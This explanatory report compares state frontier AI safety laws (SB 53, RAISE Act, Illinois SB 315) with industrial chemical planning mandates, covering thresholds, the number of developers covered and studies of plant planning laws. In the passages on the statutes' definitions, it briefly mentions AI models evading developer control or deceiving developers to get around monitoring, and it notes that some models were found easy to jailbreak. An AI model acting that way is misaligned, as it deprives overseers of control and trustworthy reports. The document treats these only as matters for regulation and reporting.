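# Frontier AI safety laws for a handful of developers and planning laws for thousands of industrial facilities

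## How laws that require firms to write their own safety plans work

Management-based regulation requires a firm to analyse its own risks, write a plan for managing them and act on it, but does not specify what technology the firm must use or what result it must achieve. Since the late 1980s, American governments have applied it to thousands of industrial facilities that handle dangerous chemicals, including refrigerated warehouses. In 2025 and 2026, California, New York and Illinois enacted laws of the same kind for the handful of companies that train the most powerful artificial intelligence (AI) models.

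### Rules about equipment, results and management

Most safety rules that people meet in daily life require either a particular technology or a particular result. A law that every new car must have seat belts requires a technology, so the manufacturer must fit them even if its engineers have thought of something better. A town that limits the noise a bar may make after midnight requires a result, and the owner can choose to meet the limit by soundproofing the walls, turning down the music or closing early.

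US food safety regulators use management-based rules for seafood, juice and meat. Each processor must study its own production line, identify where germs could contaminate its products, and run a system to control them. The regulation scholars Coglianese and Nash give this example in *Management-Based Strategies for Improving Private Sector Environmental Performance*, an early survey of the approach. They write that older environmental law treated the firm as a "black box" because the government specified what equipment went in or what pollution came out, and ignored how managers ran the firm. Management-based rules regulate how firms are managed.

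Coglianese and Nash give two main reasons for a government to require firms to write their own plans. First, managers know far more than any regulator about their own operations, and a law that makes them look for their own largest risks uses that knowledge. Second, rules that require particular equipment or limit results are poorly suited to some problems. Chemical accidents often come from several things going wrong together inside an organisation, such as a worn valve, a new operator and a skipped check, and no single piece of equipment prevents that. A limit on results does little better, because an inspector can measure what leaves a chimney every day but can't tell from a lack of explosions whether a plant is safe or has only been lucky.

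Supporters of the AI laws reason in much the same way. *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), a report from the American Enterprise Institute, a Washington think tank, calls mandatory transparency the right starting point for a technology that changes faster than prescriptive rules can follow. This argument explains why a legislature might choose this kind of law, but not whether the law works. Coglianese and Nash were cautious on that point. They thought the approach deserved more use but advised against making it the main means of environmental protection.

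### Planning mandates for industrial plants

A planning mandate is a management-based law for industrial plants. A well-known example is the Massachusetts Toxics Use Reduction Act of 1989, which aims to get manufacturers to use smaller amounts of toxic chemicals so that less reaches the air, the drains or the workers. Coglianese and Nash point out that the legislature required managers to plan but set no emissions limit and named no control equipment. The act covers plants in certain industries that have ten or more full-time employees and use a listed chemical above a set yearly amount.

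A metal-finishing shop that cleans its parts with a toxic solvent, for example, reports to the state every year how much solvent it used and how much left the process as waste. Every two years it also writes or updates a plan. To do this, the shop traces the solvent through each stage of production, from delivery to waste drum, and calculates its full cost, including disposal and protective gear. It then lists ways to use less, such as a water-based cleaner or a sealed machine. It checks whether each would work and make financial sense, and records which ones it intends to adopt and when. A state-certified planner, who may be an employee or an outside consultant, must certify the plan.

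The plant keeps its plan on site, where state inspectors can read it, and sends only a summary to the Massachusetts Department of Environmental Protection. A plant faces penalties if it fails to report or to plan, but not if it finds a cleaner process and doesn't adopt it, because the act lets the firm decide whether to carry out its plan. The Massachusetts law therefore lacks the last part of the definition, the duty to act. The legislature was counting on managers to want the savings once they had been required to calculate them.

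In 1990 Congress directed two federal agencies to write rules to prevent chemical disasters. The Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), which protects workers, issued its Process Safety Management standard in 1992. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) issued the Risk Management Program in 1996 to protect people outside the plant. Both rules require a plant to assess the risks of its operations, develop procedures to prevent accidents and keep improving its management. A refrigerated warehouse with more than 10,000 pounds of ammonia in its cooling system normally falls under both.

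Under the OSHA standard, the warehouse first gathers written information about the ammonia, the pipes and the pressures. A team that includes someone with experience of that process then does a process hazard analysis, a methodical search for ways a part or a person could fail and let the ammonia out. The standard lists methods the team may use, and the team must repeat the analysis at least every five years. The employer has to resolve the team's recommendations and document how it did so. It must also write operating procedures, train its staff, maintain the equipment and review any change to the process before making it.

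The employer must also audit its own compliance at least every three years and investigate any incident that caused, or could reasonably have caused, a catastrophic release. It does not routinely send any of this paperwork to OSHA. Workers and their representatives have a right to see the hazard analysis, and OSHA's inspectors see it when they visit. If the warehouse has not met the standard, OSHA can issue a citation, propose a fine and require the employer to fix the problem.

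The Risk Management Program also addresses the danger to people outside the site. The warehouse must model a worst case in which its largest vessel loses all its ammonia within ten minutes, then estimate how far a dangerous cloud would travel and how many people live within that distance. It must also list its serious accidents from the past five years, run a prevention programme, and arrange with local emergency services how to respond to a release. For the more hazardous processes, the prevention programme closely follows the OSHA standard.

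All this goes into a risk management plan, which the plant files with the EPA and renews at least every five years. The agency can audit the plan and require the plant to revise it. It can also inspect the site and seek penalties if the plant has neglected its prevention programme. The public has access to much of the plan, but for security reasons can read the worst-case details only in federal reading rooms.

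### California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act

Several AI developers wrote safety plans before any state required them. The California legislature acknowledged this in its findings, but said that not all developers reported consistently or in enough detail. SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, made the practice mandatory. Governor Gavin Newsom signed it on 29 September 2025, and it took effect on 1 January 2026.

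New York followed with the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025 and, on 27 March 2026, signed amendments that brought it into line with California's law (Davis Wright Tremaine, *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers*, 2026). The amended act takes effect on 1 January 2027, and much of its wording is identical to California's.

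Both acts use one threshold for computing and another for revenue to decide which companies they cover and what each must do. A frontier model is a general-purpose model, adaptable to many tasks (a "foundation model"), that took more than 10^26 computing operations to train, including any later training. Any company that trains one is a frontier developer, and it counts as a large one if it and its affiliates together had more than $500 million in revenue in the preceding calendar year. The planning duties apply to large frontier developers, while smaller ones must make a few disclosures.

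The laws define catastrophic risk narrowly. *California SB 53* (2025), a statute in AGORA's online archive of AI laws, defines it as a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will materially contribute, in a single incident, to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people or to more than $1 billion in property damage. The model must do this by giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; by carrying out, with no meaningful human oversight, a cyberattack or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it; or by evading the control of its developer or user. Neither act covers biased decisions, invasions of privacy or lost jobs.

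**The framework.** The central document is the frontier AI framework, in which a large frontier developer publishes how it assesses and limits catastrophic risk. The acts list ten topics for it. The developer must explain how it:

- draws on national and international standards and on industry best practice;
- sets the thresholds at which a model's capabilities could pose a catastrophic risk;
- applies safeguards when a model reaches those thresholds;
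- reviews the assessments and safeguards before releasing a model or using it extensively in-house;
- uses outside parties to test its conclusions;
- keeps the framework up to date;
- protects unreleased model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, from theft or tampering;
- identifies and responds to critical safety incidents;
- governs itself so that all this happens;
- manages the risks of its own internal use of its models, including the risk that a model gets around oversight.

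The acts list the topics a safety framework must cover and leave the content to the developer. Neither sets a capability threshold or includes a list of methods like OSHA's for hazard analysis. California's framework must describe how the developer "approaches" each topic. New York's must describe "in detail" how the developer "handles" it (New York State Senate, *Transparency requirements*, 2026), which gives a regulator a somewhat firmer basis for enforcement. The developer must review the framework at least once a year and, after making a material change, has 30 days to publish the new text and its reasons. It may redact trade secrets and passages that would endanger security if it describes what it removed and keeps the full version for five years.

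A frontier developer of any size must publish a transparency report by the day it releases a new or substantially modified frontier model. The report must give the model's release date, languages, intended uses and restrictions, and a way to contact the developer. Large developers must also summarize their catastrophic-risk assessments and the results, and state how far outside evaluators took part. The "system cards" that AI companies already publish with their models can serve as the report.

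**Internal use.** Developers use models internally before releasing them, so a duty that began only at release would miss part of the risk. Every three months, a large frontier developer must send the state a confidential summary of any assessment it has made of catastrophic risk from internal use. Under California's act, the developer may choose another reasonable schedule if it notifies the state, while under New York's, the state office must agree to the change. Neither act sets a minimum number of assessments.

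**Incident reports.** Both acts define a critical safety incident as one of four events:

- someone gains access to, alters or steals a frontier model's weights, and death or bodily injury results;
- a catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm;
- a developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or bodily injury;
- a model deceives its own developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test meant to provoke such behaviour and in a way that shows materially increased catastrophic risk.

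California gives developers 15 days from discovering an incident to report it. New York gives them 72 hours from when they have reason to believe an incident has occurred, under the New York State Senate's *Reporting* (2026). If there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury, both states require the developer to alert a suitable authority within 24 hours.

Three of the four events that count as critical safety incidents involve harm that has already happened. The theft of a frontier model's weights, for example, counts only if it results in death or injury. The OSHA standard is broader because it also requires employers to investigate near misses, though they keep the findings on site. The AI reports go to the state but are exempt from public-records law. The public gets an anonymised yearly summary, starting in January 2027 in California and January 2028 in New York.

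Three state offices administer California's SB 53. The Office of Emergency Services receives the incident reports and internal-use summaries. The Department of Technology advises each year on whether the law's definitions still fit the technology. *California’s SB 53*, a guide to the law from the Future of Privacy Forum, a think tank, explains that the department can only recommend changes to the definitions, which the legislature must then pass. Only the Attorney General can sue to enforce the law.

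New York concentrates more responsibility in a single new office within the Department of Financial Services, which regulates banks and insurers. *An Act to amend the general business law* (New York State Senate, 2026) lets the office write rules, which may include further reporting duties and a requirement that developers send it their frameworks. *Large frontier developer disclosure* (New York State Senate, 2026) also bars a large frontier developer from operating a frontier model in the state unless it has filed a statement of its ownership and contacts, renewable every two years, and paid its share of the office's costs. Developers that file late risk a penalty of $1,000 a day.

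In California, a large frontier developer faces a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation. The New York State Senate's *Violations* (2026) sets that state's maximum at $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. For a company just above the revenue threshold, $1 million is at most 0.2% of a year's revenue. The penalties cover missing documents, unreported incidents, materially false statements about risk, and failing to comply with the developer's own framework. The developer thus writes the standard by which the Attorney General later judges it. Neither act provides for an agency to approve a framework or send it back for revision, as the EPA can do with a risk management plan. The penalty clauses mention only large developers, so a smaller frontier developer has reporting duties but faces no matching fine.

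Employees are another source of information in California. SB 53 forbids frontier developers to retaliate against staff responsible for managing critical safety risks who report a breach of the act or a specific and substantial danger from catastrophic risk. Large developers must also run an anonymous internal reporting channel and give monthly updates to anyone who uses it. New York's act has no equivalent section.

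Illinois became the third state with such a law when Governor JB Pritzker signed SB 315 in July 2026. It largely follows the other two states' laws but adds a yearly compliance audit by an independent third party. Levi, Ridgway and colleagues call the audit a significant step beyond those laws in *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026). Registration begins on 1 January 2027, the framework and audit duties begin a year later, and penalties match New York's, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026).

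### The plant laws and the AI laws side by side

| Law | Who writes the plan | Who can see it | If the firm does not follow it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Massachusetts Toxics Use Reduction Act | Each plant; a certified planner certifies it | State inspectors; the state receives a summary | No penalty for leaving options unused; penalties for failing to plan or report |
| OSHA Process Safety Management | Each employer, for each hazardous process | Workers and OSHA inspectors, on site | Citation, fine and duty to correct |
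| EPA Risk Management Program | Each plant | The EPA, which holds it on file; the public in part | Orders and civil penalties |
| SB 53 (California) | Each large frontier developer, for its frontier models | Anyone, apart from redactions | Up to $1 million per violation |
| RAISE Act (New York) | Each large frontier developer, for its frontier models | Anyone, apart from redactions | Up to $1 million, then up to $3 million per violation |

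The AI frameworks are far more public than most plant plans, and a developer can be penalized for not following its own framework, whereas Massachusetts does not hold factories to their plans. The federal accident rules specify much more exactly how a firm must do its analysis. A chemical company with twenty sites writes twenty sets of plans, each about particular tanks and pipes, while an AI developer writes one framework for all its frontier models.

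Frontier AI safety laws and industrial planning laws both depend on plans that the regulated firms write themselves. The industrial laws developed around thousands of plants. Regulators could compare these plants with one another but could not watch each one closely. SB 53 and the RAISE Act apply the same method to a handful of developers. Does it still work with so few firms, and what can a state do with them that it could not do with thousands?

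## How many plants and how many developers the laws cover

The EPA counted about 11,740 plants covered by the Risk Management Program when it revised the rule in March 2024. It can be that exact because every covered plant must file a plan. The AI laws of California and New York probably cover between five and fifteen large developers, but no public record yet gives an exact number. The first figure is a number of sites and the second is a number of companies.

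OSHA has no comparable list for its Process Safety Management standard, because employers do not register under it. The number of workplaces covered is probably of the same order of magnitude as the EPA's, since ammonia warehouses and many chemical plants fall under both rules. Some facilities fall under only one. In many states, for example, federal OSHA has no authority over local government employers, so the EPA's rule may be the only one of the two that covers a city waterworks that stores chlorine.

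State planning laws cover fewer plants. In the early 2020s, roughly 400 to 500 plants a year reported under the Massachusetts Toxics Use Reduction Act. A plant that cuts its chemical use below the act's yearly threshold is no longer covered. More developers come under the AI laws over time, because they use more computing every year and the computing threshold stays the same.

### How the two thresholds work

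A large frontier developer has to pass both the computing threshold and the revenue threshold. The New York State Senate's *Section 1420 Definitions* (2026) counts towards the computing threshold both the original training run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning (training by reward) or other material modification. If a company trains a model with 7 × 10^25 operations and then uses another 4 × 10^25 for reinforcement learning, the total of 1.1 × 10^26 passes the threshold of 10^26, so the result is a frontier model. The company becomes a frontier developer earlier, when it starts a training run that it intends to take past the threshold.

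The developer must use that much computing itself. A start-up that downloads another firm's frontier model and adjusts it with 10^24 operations therefore seems to fall outside the act. Davis Wright Tremaine, a law firm, likewise reads the New York act as excluding companies that only use, host or build on other developers' models. The definition has no clause on distillation, in which a developer trains a small model on the outputs of a larger one, so a copy of a frontier model distilled with little computing may also fall outside the act.

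The revenue threshold looks back to the preceding calendar year and takes in the developer's affiliates. Four cases show how the two tests combine.

The oil company Saudi Aramco has trained its own language model. Epoch AI, a nonprofit that tracks AI development, estimated that the training took 1.1 × 10^25 operations, about a ninth of the threshold. So Aramco has no duties for that model under either act, however high its revenue.

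Suppose a start-up raises $3 billion from investors, trains a model with 3 × 10^26 operations and has $20 million in sales. It is a frontier developer but not a large one, because investment does not count as revenue. It must publish a basic transparency report and report critical safety incidents, but it need not publish a framework. If its sales pass $500 million in 2027, the heavier duties of a large developer begin in 2028.

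DeepSeek, a Chinese company, publishes its model weights for anyone to download. Singer and Phillips-Robins (2025), in *California Just Passed the First U.S. Frontier AI Law*, noted that its latest models fell below the computing threshold, although US government tests had found them far easier to hijack or jailbreak than similar models from OpenAI and Anthropic. A later DeepSeek model might cross the threshold. According to IRMI, a risk and insurance publisher, the New York act applies to models developed, deployed or operating wholly or partly in the state. Deploying includes letting third parties copy a model, so posting the weights online would arguably count as deployment in the state. New York would still have to collect any fine from a company in China, and a local business that only ran the downloaded model would have no developer's duties.

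A developer's revenue includes that of its affiliates, meaning anyone who controls the developer, anyone it controls, or anyone under the same control. Google DeepMind therefore counts the revenue of its parent, Alphabet, and xAI counts that of SpaceX, which now owns it. A group cannot escape the laws by placing its models in a subsidiary that sells nothing. Minority investors do not control the developer, so Amazon's stake in Anthropic does not add Amazon's revenue to Anthropic's.

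California's lawmakers narrowed these tests late in the process to meet objections to the bill. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025), an analysis written two weeks before the signing, reports that lawmakers raised the revenue threshold from $100 million to $500 million, removed foundation models below the computing threshold, and dropped a provision letting the Attorney General change by regulation which developers the law covers. SB 1047, the broader bill that Governor Newsom vetoed in 2024, used the same computing threshold but paired it with a training cost above $100 million. A cost test would cover the start-up in the second case, whereas the revenue test exempts it from the framework requirement.

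Thresholds also give companies a reason to stay just below them. Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law?* reports concern that developers will keep their training runs under 10^26 operations or structure their businesses to avoid the revenue threshold. Counting affiliates' revenue and later training toward the thresholds blocks the easiest ways to do this. A company that actually trains a smaller model is not covered, as the legislature intended.

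### Which developers the acts cover in December 2026

New York's list of registered developers should largely settle how many developers the laws cover, but the state's act doesn't take effect until 1 January 2027. For now, the best evidence is what companies have published. Anthropic announced a framework for California's SB 53 in December 2025, shortly before that law took effect. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) reports that OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI also published or updated fuller frameworks as American and European deadlines approached.

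A published framework does not prove that SB 53 covers a company, because the company may have published it to comply with European Union rules, which have a lower computing threshold. But SB 53 very likely covers all five companies. They belong to groups with revenue far above $500 million, and Epoch AI treats the same five as the leading developers in its estimates of who uses the world's AI chips.

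*Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, lists twelve companies with published safety policies in December 2025. Besides the five, they were Amazon, Cohere, G42, Magic, Microsoft, Naver and Nvidia. These policies are voluntary, and many followed a promise that sixteen companies made at a summit in Seoul in May 2024 and four more joined later. Some signatories, including Mistral, Minimax and Zhipu, had still not published a safety framework, according to METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies*. A company can make the promise or publish a policy without having trained a model using more than 10^26 operations, so the list doesn't show which companies SB 53 covers. Anthropic now keeps a voluntary policy alongside the one required by law, and OpenAI began to do the same in May 2026, according to TensorFeed, an AI news site.

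Amazon, Microsoft and Nvidia are the most likely additions to the five. Each has ample revenue and trains its own models, but public evidence does not show that any of them has passed the computing threshold. Selling access to OpenAI's models does not make Microsoft a frontier developer. Magic, a coding start-up, and Cohere, which sells models to businesses, may have too little revenue to be covered even if they pass the computing threshold. ByteDance and Huawei would meet the revenue threshold, but it is uncertain whether their models are large enough and whether state law reaches them.

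Estimates made when SB 53 passed vary widely. Brookings put the number of covered companies at five to eight and named Microsoft among them. The same article says no current model meets the threshold, but then no company could be covered as a large developer, and Epoch's figures contradict the claim. The United States Studies Centre's *Landmark laws for AI transparency* counted three models, from developers such as OpenAI and xAI. Singer and Phillips-Robins found "only a few" models over the threshold and expected other major laboratories to cross it soon. The estimates disagree partly because some count companies and others count models, and three models may belong to two companies. The rest of the disagreement comes from weak data on how much computing each model took.

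The table gives Epoch's estimates for eight developers from mid-2025, shortly before California passed the law. Each figure is for the developer's largest model for which Epoch had a numerical estimate.

| Developer | Model | Estimated training operations | Share of the 10^26 threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| xAI | Grok-3 | 4.6 × 10^26 | 460% |
| Anthropic | Claude Opus 4 | 1.5 × 10^26 (speculative) | 150% |
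| OpenAI | GPT-4.5 | 6.4 × 10^25 | 64% |
| Meta | Llama 4 Behemoth (in training) | 5.2 × 10^25 | 52% |
| ByteDance | Doubao-pro | 2.5 × 10^25 | 25% |
| Mistral | Mistral Large 2 | 2.1 × 10^25 | 21% |
| Nvidia | Nemotron-4 340B | 1.8 × 10^25 | 18% |
| Saudi Aramco | Metabrain | 1.1 × 10^25 | 11% |

Only xAI was clearly over the threshold. Epoch estimated that training Claude Opus 4 took between 5 × 10^25 and 2 × 10^26 operations, a range that includes the threshold. When a developer discloses too little, Epoch often estimates the computing from the model's scores on standard tests. When it tried this on models whose training it knew, its estimates were off by a factor of 2.2 on average. If its estimate for GPT-4.5 were too low by that factor, the true figure would be 1.4 × 10^26, which may be why other analysts placed an OpenAI model above the threshold. The chart in Shen and Lim's explainer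 for the United States Studies Centre also uses Epoch's data.

The acts do little to improve these estimates, since SB 53's transparency reports need not state how much computing a model took. A developer that believes it is below the threshold publishes nothing, and the state has no routine figure for checking whether it is right. New York's new office can decide what developers must disclose when they register, so it could ask for the computing figure, but only from companies that register.

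A year after SB 53 passed, its coverage was still unsettled in California. *Trust but Verify* (2026), a report from the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, lists "which companies should be subject to these policies" among the choices the state faces as it puts the law into practice. By a reasonable count for December 2026, five companies almost certainly qualify as large frontier developers, and the total is eight if Amazon, Microsoft and Nvidia also qualify. It might reach fifteen if several large foreign groups qualify too and do business in the two states.

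### How the count grows as training runs get larger

Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (May 2025) forecasts how many models will pass various computing thresholds. It estimates the size of the largest training run each year by multiplying projected spending on chips by the computing power each dollar buys and by how long the run lasts. It then assumes that other models will be spread out below the largest one much as they have been since 2010, projects how many notable models developers will release, and counts how many of those exceed 10^26 operations.

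The middle forecast was about 10 models by 2026, 30 by the start of 2027 and 235 by 2030. The cautious forecast, in which investment levels off after disappointing progress, was 10 by 2027 and 61 by 2030. The aggressive forecast was 80 by 2027 and 528 by 2030.

So far, fewer models are publicly known than the middle forecast predicted. By October 2025, analysts could identify about three, with less than three months left to reach ten. This may reflect a lack of disclosure more than an error in the forecast. Epoch's overview of its findings, last updated in July 2026 or later, still lists Grok 4, released in July 2025, as the largest known training run, at about 5 × 10^26 operations. Epoch also estimates that training computing for leading language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020. At that pace, the largest run would have reached 2.5 × 10^27 operations by July 2026. Growth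 may have slowed sharply, but it looks likelier that developers stopped releasing enough information for outsiders to measure it, since Epoch already could not give a figure for several leading models in 2025.

Epoch also might count fewer models than a regulator would. It treats DeepSeek-V3 and DeepSeek-R1 as one model because the company made R1 by training V3 further. The state acts require a separate transparency report for a substantially modified version of a frontier model, so there could be many more reports than large training runs.

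If fivefold growth continued until mid-2027, the threshold of 10^26 operations would be less than 1% of the computing used in the largest run, and a model trained with exactly that much would be far from the frontier. Epoch's middle forecast is that 235 models will exceed the fixed threshold by 2030, but that only about 11 models released that year will use more than a tenth of the largest run's computing. The forecasters concluded that regulators would have to cope with many models or raise the threshold over time.

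The number of large developers should grow more slowly than the number of models, because each existing developer will train several of the new models and the revenue threshold will exempt most start-ups from the heavier duties. The threshold will not exempt Aramco, or a bank or carmaker that trains a big model once computing is cheap enough. If the California legislature does not change the definitions, the number of large developers could rise from a handful to a few dozen by 2030, and many of them would be companies whose main business is not AI.

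### Plants, companies and models as units

Comparing 11,740 plants with five or fifteen companies may exaggerate the difference, since one chemical company may own dozens of the plants and one AI developer runs many models. The gap is narrower if the comparison counts owners instead of plants, or models instead of developers.

Counting owners instead of plants narrows the gap with the federal programme, but not enough to support the objection. If the average owner had ten plants, there would still be about 1,170 owners, and ten is a generous assumption because many plants belong to small firms and local utilities. For there to be only fifteen owners, each would have to own nearly 800 plants. Counting models instead of developers does not close the gap either, since even 30 models would be fewer than one for every 390 plants.

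The objection is stronger against the Massachusetts act. The act covers about 450 plants, only fifteen times the number of models Epoch expected by the start of 2027. By 2030, under the middle forecast, there would be about half as many models as plants. Anyone who compares AI developers with "thousands of plants" should therefore say which planning law they mean.

But a model is not a good equivalent of a plant, because models from one developer share more of their risk management than plants owned by one company do. Epoch's mid-2025 list had 33 models estimated to have been trained with 10^25 operations or more, the European threshold. OpenAI had made eight of them, Google six and Anthropic five. The same managers and much the same tests were used for all eight OpenAI models, so they don't provide eight independent examples of how to manage risk. Two plants owned by one chemical company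 also share a head office and a safety department, but they have different tanks, neighbours and hazard analysts, and each has its own plan that an inspector can compare with the other's.

A regulator would need to count models to estimate how many documents will arrive, and firms to judge how many independent approaches to safety exist or how many companies might lobby together. The federal programme would still have about 78 plant owners for each AI developer, even if the average owner had ten plants and the AI laws covered fifteen companies.

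### Regulating the company or the model

SB 53 and the RAISE Act decide coverage with both a model-based threshold, the amount of computing used to train a single model, and an entity-based threshold, the company's revenue. Most of a covered company's duties are also entity-based, most importantly the single framework.

In *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (2025), a paper for the Carnegie Endowment, Dean Ball and Ketan Ramakrishnan go further and argue that the law should single out certain large developers by the company's characteristics. They suggest yearly spending on AI research and development as one possible test. They consider computing a weak measure because developers now get large gains from methods other than a bigger initial training run, so any fixed number of operations soon catches harmless models or misses dangerous ones. They also argue that danger can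 arise before there is a finished product for a model-based rule to cover. Thieves can steal a company's model weights, or the company can lose control of an unreleased model on its own computers.

On the cases above, a spending test does better than the present thresholds at identifying companies that could build something dangerous. It would catch the start-up with $3 billion in funding and hardly any sales, which could be working on models as powerful as anyone's, and would probably spare an oil company that trains one modest model as a side project. Research spending is a better sign of this ability than revenue, which shows whether a company can afford lawyers and safety staff.

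Neither test covers companies that fall below it. Newsom raised this objection when he vetoed SB 1047, writing that a law aimed only at the most expensive models could give the public "a false sense of security", because smaller, specialised models might prove equally dangerous. A year later he signed SB 53, which has the same computing threshold. In its analysis of that bill, the committee accepted part of his objection, acknowledging that a model capable of catastrophic harm may need less computing as training becomes more efficient.

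Epoch looked for biology models above 10^25 operations and found none, so every biological model it knew of was at least ten times too small for the state threshold of 10^26. The acts also cover only general-purpose models, so they would exclude a system built solely to design proteins or viruses, however much computing it took. A company-based test would cover such a system only if its maker were also a large AI developer.

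The European Union's AI Act presumes that a model trained with more than 10^25 operations poses systemic risk. Regulators may also consider a model's abilities, its number of users and other evidence, and a scientific panel can alert them to models below the threshold. Officials can therefore apply the full set of duties to a dangerous model that took less computing power to train, without applying them to every small developer. But this approach requires officials who can recognise such a model, and it leaves companies less sure which duties apply to them.

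California set fixed thresholds for computing and revenue so that companies can be certain whether the act covers them. The state's Office of Emergency Services accepts incident reports from the public, and the act encourages frontier developers to report incidents involving their smaller foundation models, but neither provision requires a company outside the thresholds to report anything. The Department of Technology must send the legislature its first recommendations on the definitions by 1 January 2027, and these may include criteria based on what a model can do.

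## What studies of thousands of plants found, and why ten firms cannot be studied the same way

Economists could test planning mandates by comparing thousands of plants that had to write plans with thousands of others in states without such laws. The main study found that plants under a mandate cut their toxic releases by 30% more than other plants, though the plants reported their own figures. Nobody can repeat that study on the frontier AI laws because they cover too few companies, the same companies fall under every state's law, and the harms legislators want to prevent are rare.

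### Fourteen states with planning laws

During the 1990s, fourteen states adopted laws that required plants to plan how to reduce toxic chemicals and to file public progress reports. Bennear (2007), in *Are management-based regulations effective?*, treated this as a natural experiment, following just over 31,000 manufacturing plants to see whether those in the fourteen states changed more than those elsewhere. Her data came from the Toxics Release Inventory, a federal register in which larger manufacturers have reported their yearly releases of listed chemicals since the late 1980s. Because the register is national, it has the same kind of figures for plants with and without a planning law.

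She looked at three outcomes:

- the total pounds of listed chemicals a plant released;
- how far it took steps to prevent pollution at the source, such as switching to a less toxic solvent;
- the number of listed chemicals it reported.

Plants under planning laws reduced the total pounds they released by more than other plants did, and were more likely to take steps to cut pollution at the source. In summarizing her results, Bennear mentions no similar improvement in the number of chemicals reported. Stavins and Miller put the extra reduction in releases at 30% in *Regulating Pollution Through Information Disclosure*, the final report of the federally funded project behind her study. They don't make clear whether the cut was 30 percentage points larger than at other plants or 1.3 times as large.

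A simple comparison of the two groups of states would have misled Bennear. Speir's *Leveraging the Private Sector*, a review of a book to which Bennear contributed, recounts that releases at first seemed to fall much faster in the states with planning laws. But those states already had lower releases before their laws took effect. Speir concluded that this undermined any claim that the laws had caused the decline.

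The panel study deals with part of this problem by comparing changes instead of levels. Suppose the average plant's releases fall from 80,000 pounds a year to 40,000 in a planning state, and from 120,000 to 90,000 elsewhere. The final gap is 50,000 pounds, but 40,000 of that existed before the law, so the gap is a poor measure of the law's effect. Releases fell by half in the planning state and by a quarter elsewhere, and a lower starting point does not by itself explain that difference.

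The method still assumes that, without the laws, releases in both groups would have followed the same trend. That could be wrong if legislatures passed planning laws in states where firms were already cleaning up faster. To reduce this risk, Bennear controlled for the environmental attitudes of each state's residents, other regulations, characteristics of the plants and their owners, and changes over time unrelated to the laws. Her sample of 31,000 plants was large enough to estimate an effect even with all these controls.

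Stavins and Miller do not say how long the 30% difference lasted. This matters because a plant's first plan may find all the cheap ways to cut releases, leaving little for the next one. But the result fits evidence on individual projects. *The Impact of Pollution Prevention* (2015) estimated that the average source-reduction project cut releases of the targeted chemical by 9–16% in its first year. If planning laws lead to more such projects, as Bennear found, they should also lower releases.

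### Declines that happen only on paper

A plant has to report a chemical only if it uses more than a set amount in a year. If its use drops just below that amount, its reported releases fall to zero, even if the plant still emits nearly as much as before.

Stavins and Miller's project measured how much this distorts the figures in Massachusetts, where plants report their chemical use as well as their releases. Plants that stop reporting a chemical can explain why on the state's form, and about a third did. The researchers used these answers, and how close each plant had been to the threshold, to predict which of the others were still using the chemical.

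In their example, a plant reports releasing 500 pounds of each of two chemicals in 1992. In 1993 it reports 495 pounds of the first and nothing for the second, because its use of the second has dropped below the reporting threshold. Its reported total falls from 1,000 pounds to 495. But if it still releases 500 pounds of the second chemical, its true total is 995 pounds, and if those releases fell by the average 5%, the total is 970. Depending on how much of the second chemical it still releases, the plant may have cut its pollution by about half or by only 0.5%.

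Across the state, this effect could account for up to 40% of the reported decline in releases. When plants are ranked by releases, it could also put them in the wrong quarter 45% of the time.

These errors weaken Bennear's estimate but don't overturn it. Plants in every state face the federal reporting thresholds, so some of the distortion cancels out when she compares the two groups. But plants in planning states probably had an extra reason to drop below a threshold, so the distortion would not cancel out fully. In Massachusetts, a plant that did so could escape the planning duty as well as the reporting duty.

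### A partial check from a wider set of programmes

Bui (2011), in *The Impact of Quasi-Regulatory Mechanisms on Polluting Behavior*, used the same federal register to study a broader group of policies, made up of 38 state pollution-prevention programmes and the federal Pollution Prevention Act of 1990. She followed 7,157 plants that reported every year from 1988 to 2003. Many states offered technical advice, training or grants. Some charged plants a fee for filing reports or fined them for not filing. She did not estimate the effect of the duty to write a plan separately, so her study is only a partial check on Bennear's.

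On average, plants released about 40% less after their state adopted a programme than before. After accounting for nationwide changes from year to year and differences between industries and plants, Bui estimated that adoption itself reduced releases by only about 12%. A before-and-after comparison would have made the programmes look more than three times as effective as they were.

The effect was about 24% in states that adopted a programme before 1990, but only around 5% in states that adopted later, which is too small to distinguish from chance. Bui suspects that plants in the later states had already picked up ideas from elsewhere. She also tested her method by pretending that the late-adopting states had started in 1987. She found no significant effect, which makes it less likely that her main result came from an unrelated trend.

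Her estimate for the federal act is much less convincing. She credits it with cutting average releases by 65–76%, but she gets these figures by reading the coefficients of a logarithmic model as percentages, which overstates large effects. The correct conversion gives about 48–53%. A bigger problem is that the act applied to the whole country at once, so there were no plants outside it for comparison. Congress also tightened the Clean Air Act in 1990, and many of the same chemicals fell under both laws.

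In a later version of the study, *The Impact of Voluntary Programs on Polluting Behavior* (2011), Bui and Kapon instead used the size of each state's federal grants, which varied enough to allow a comparison. They found that every $100,000 in grants was associated with a 1–1.5% fall in the average plant's releases. They estimated that state programmes reduced releases by 11–15%, close to Bui's earlier figure.

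Bui's results on monitoring are harder to interpret. Plants in states that charged filing fees reported releases roughly a fifth higher than she would otherwise have expected. She doubts that the fees made plants pollute more. A plant that thinks officials are watching has reason to err on the high side, because officials are more likely to punish it for reporting too little than too much. Fines for failing to report lowered releases only of chemicals that regulators could easily check. Better monitoring can therefore raise or lower reported pollution, regardless of how actual pollution changes.

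Bui also found that plants' response to some programmes weakened over the years, possibly because they had cut pollution to prevent stricter rules and made less effort when those rules never came. She leaves open whether the improvement was permanent.

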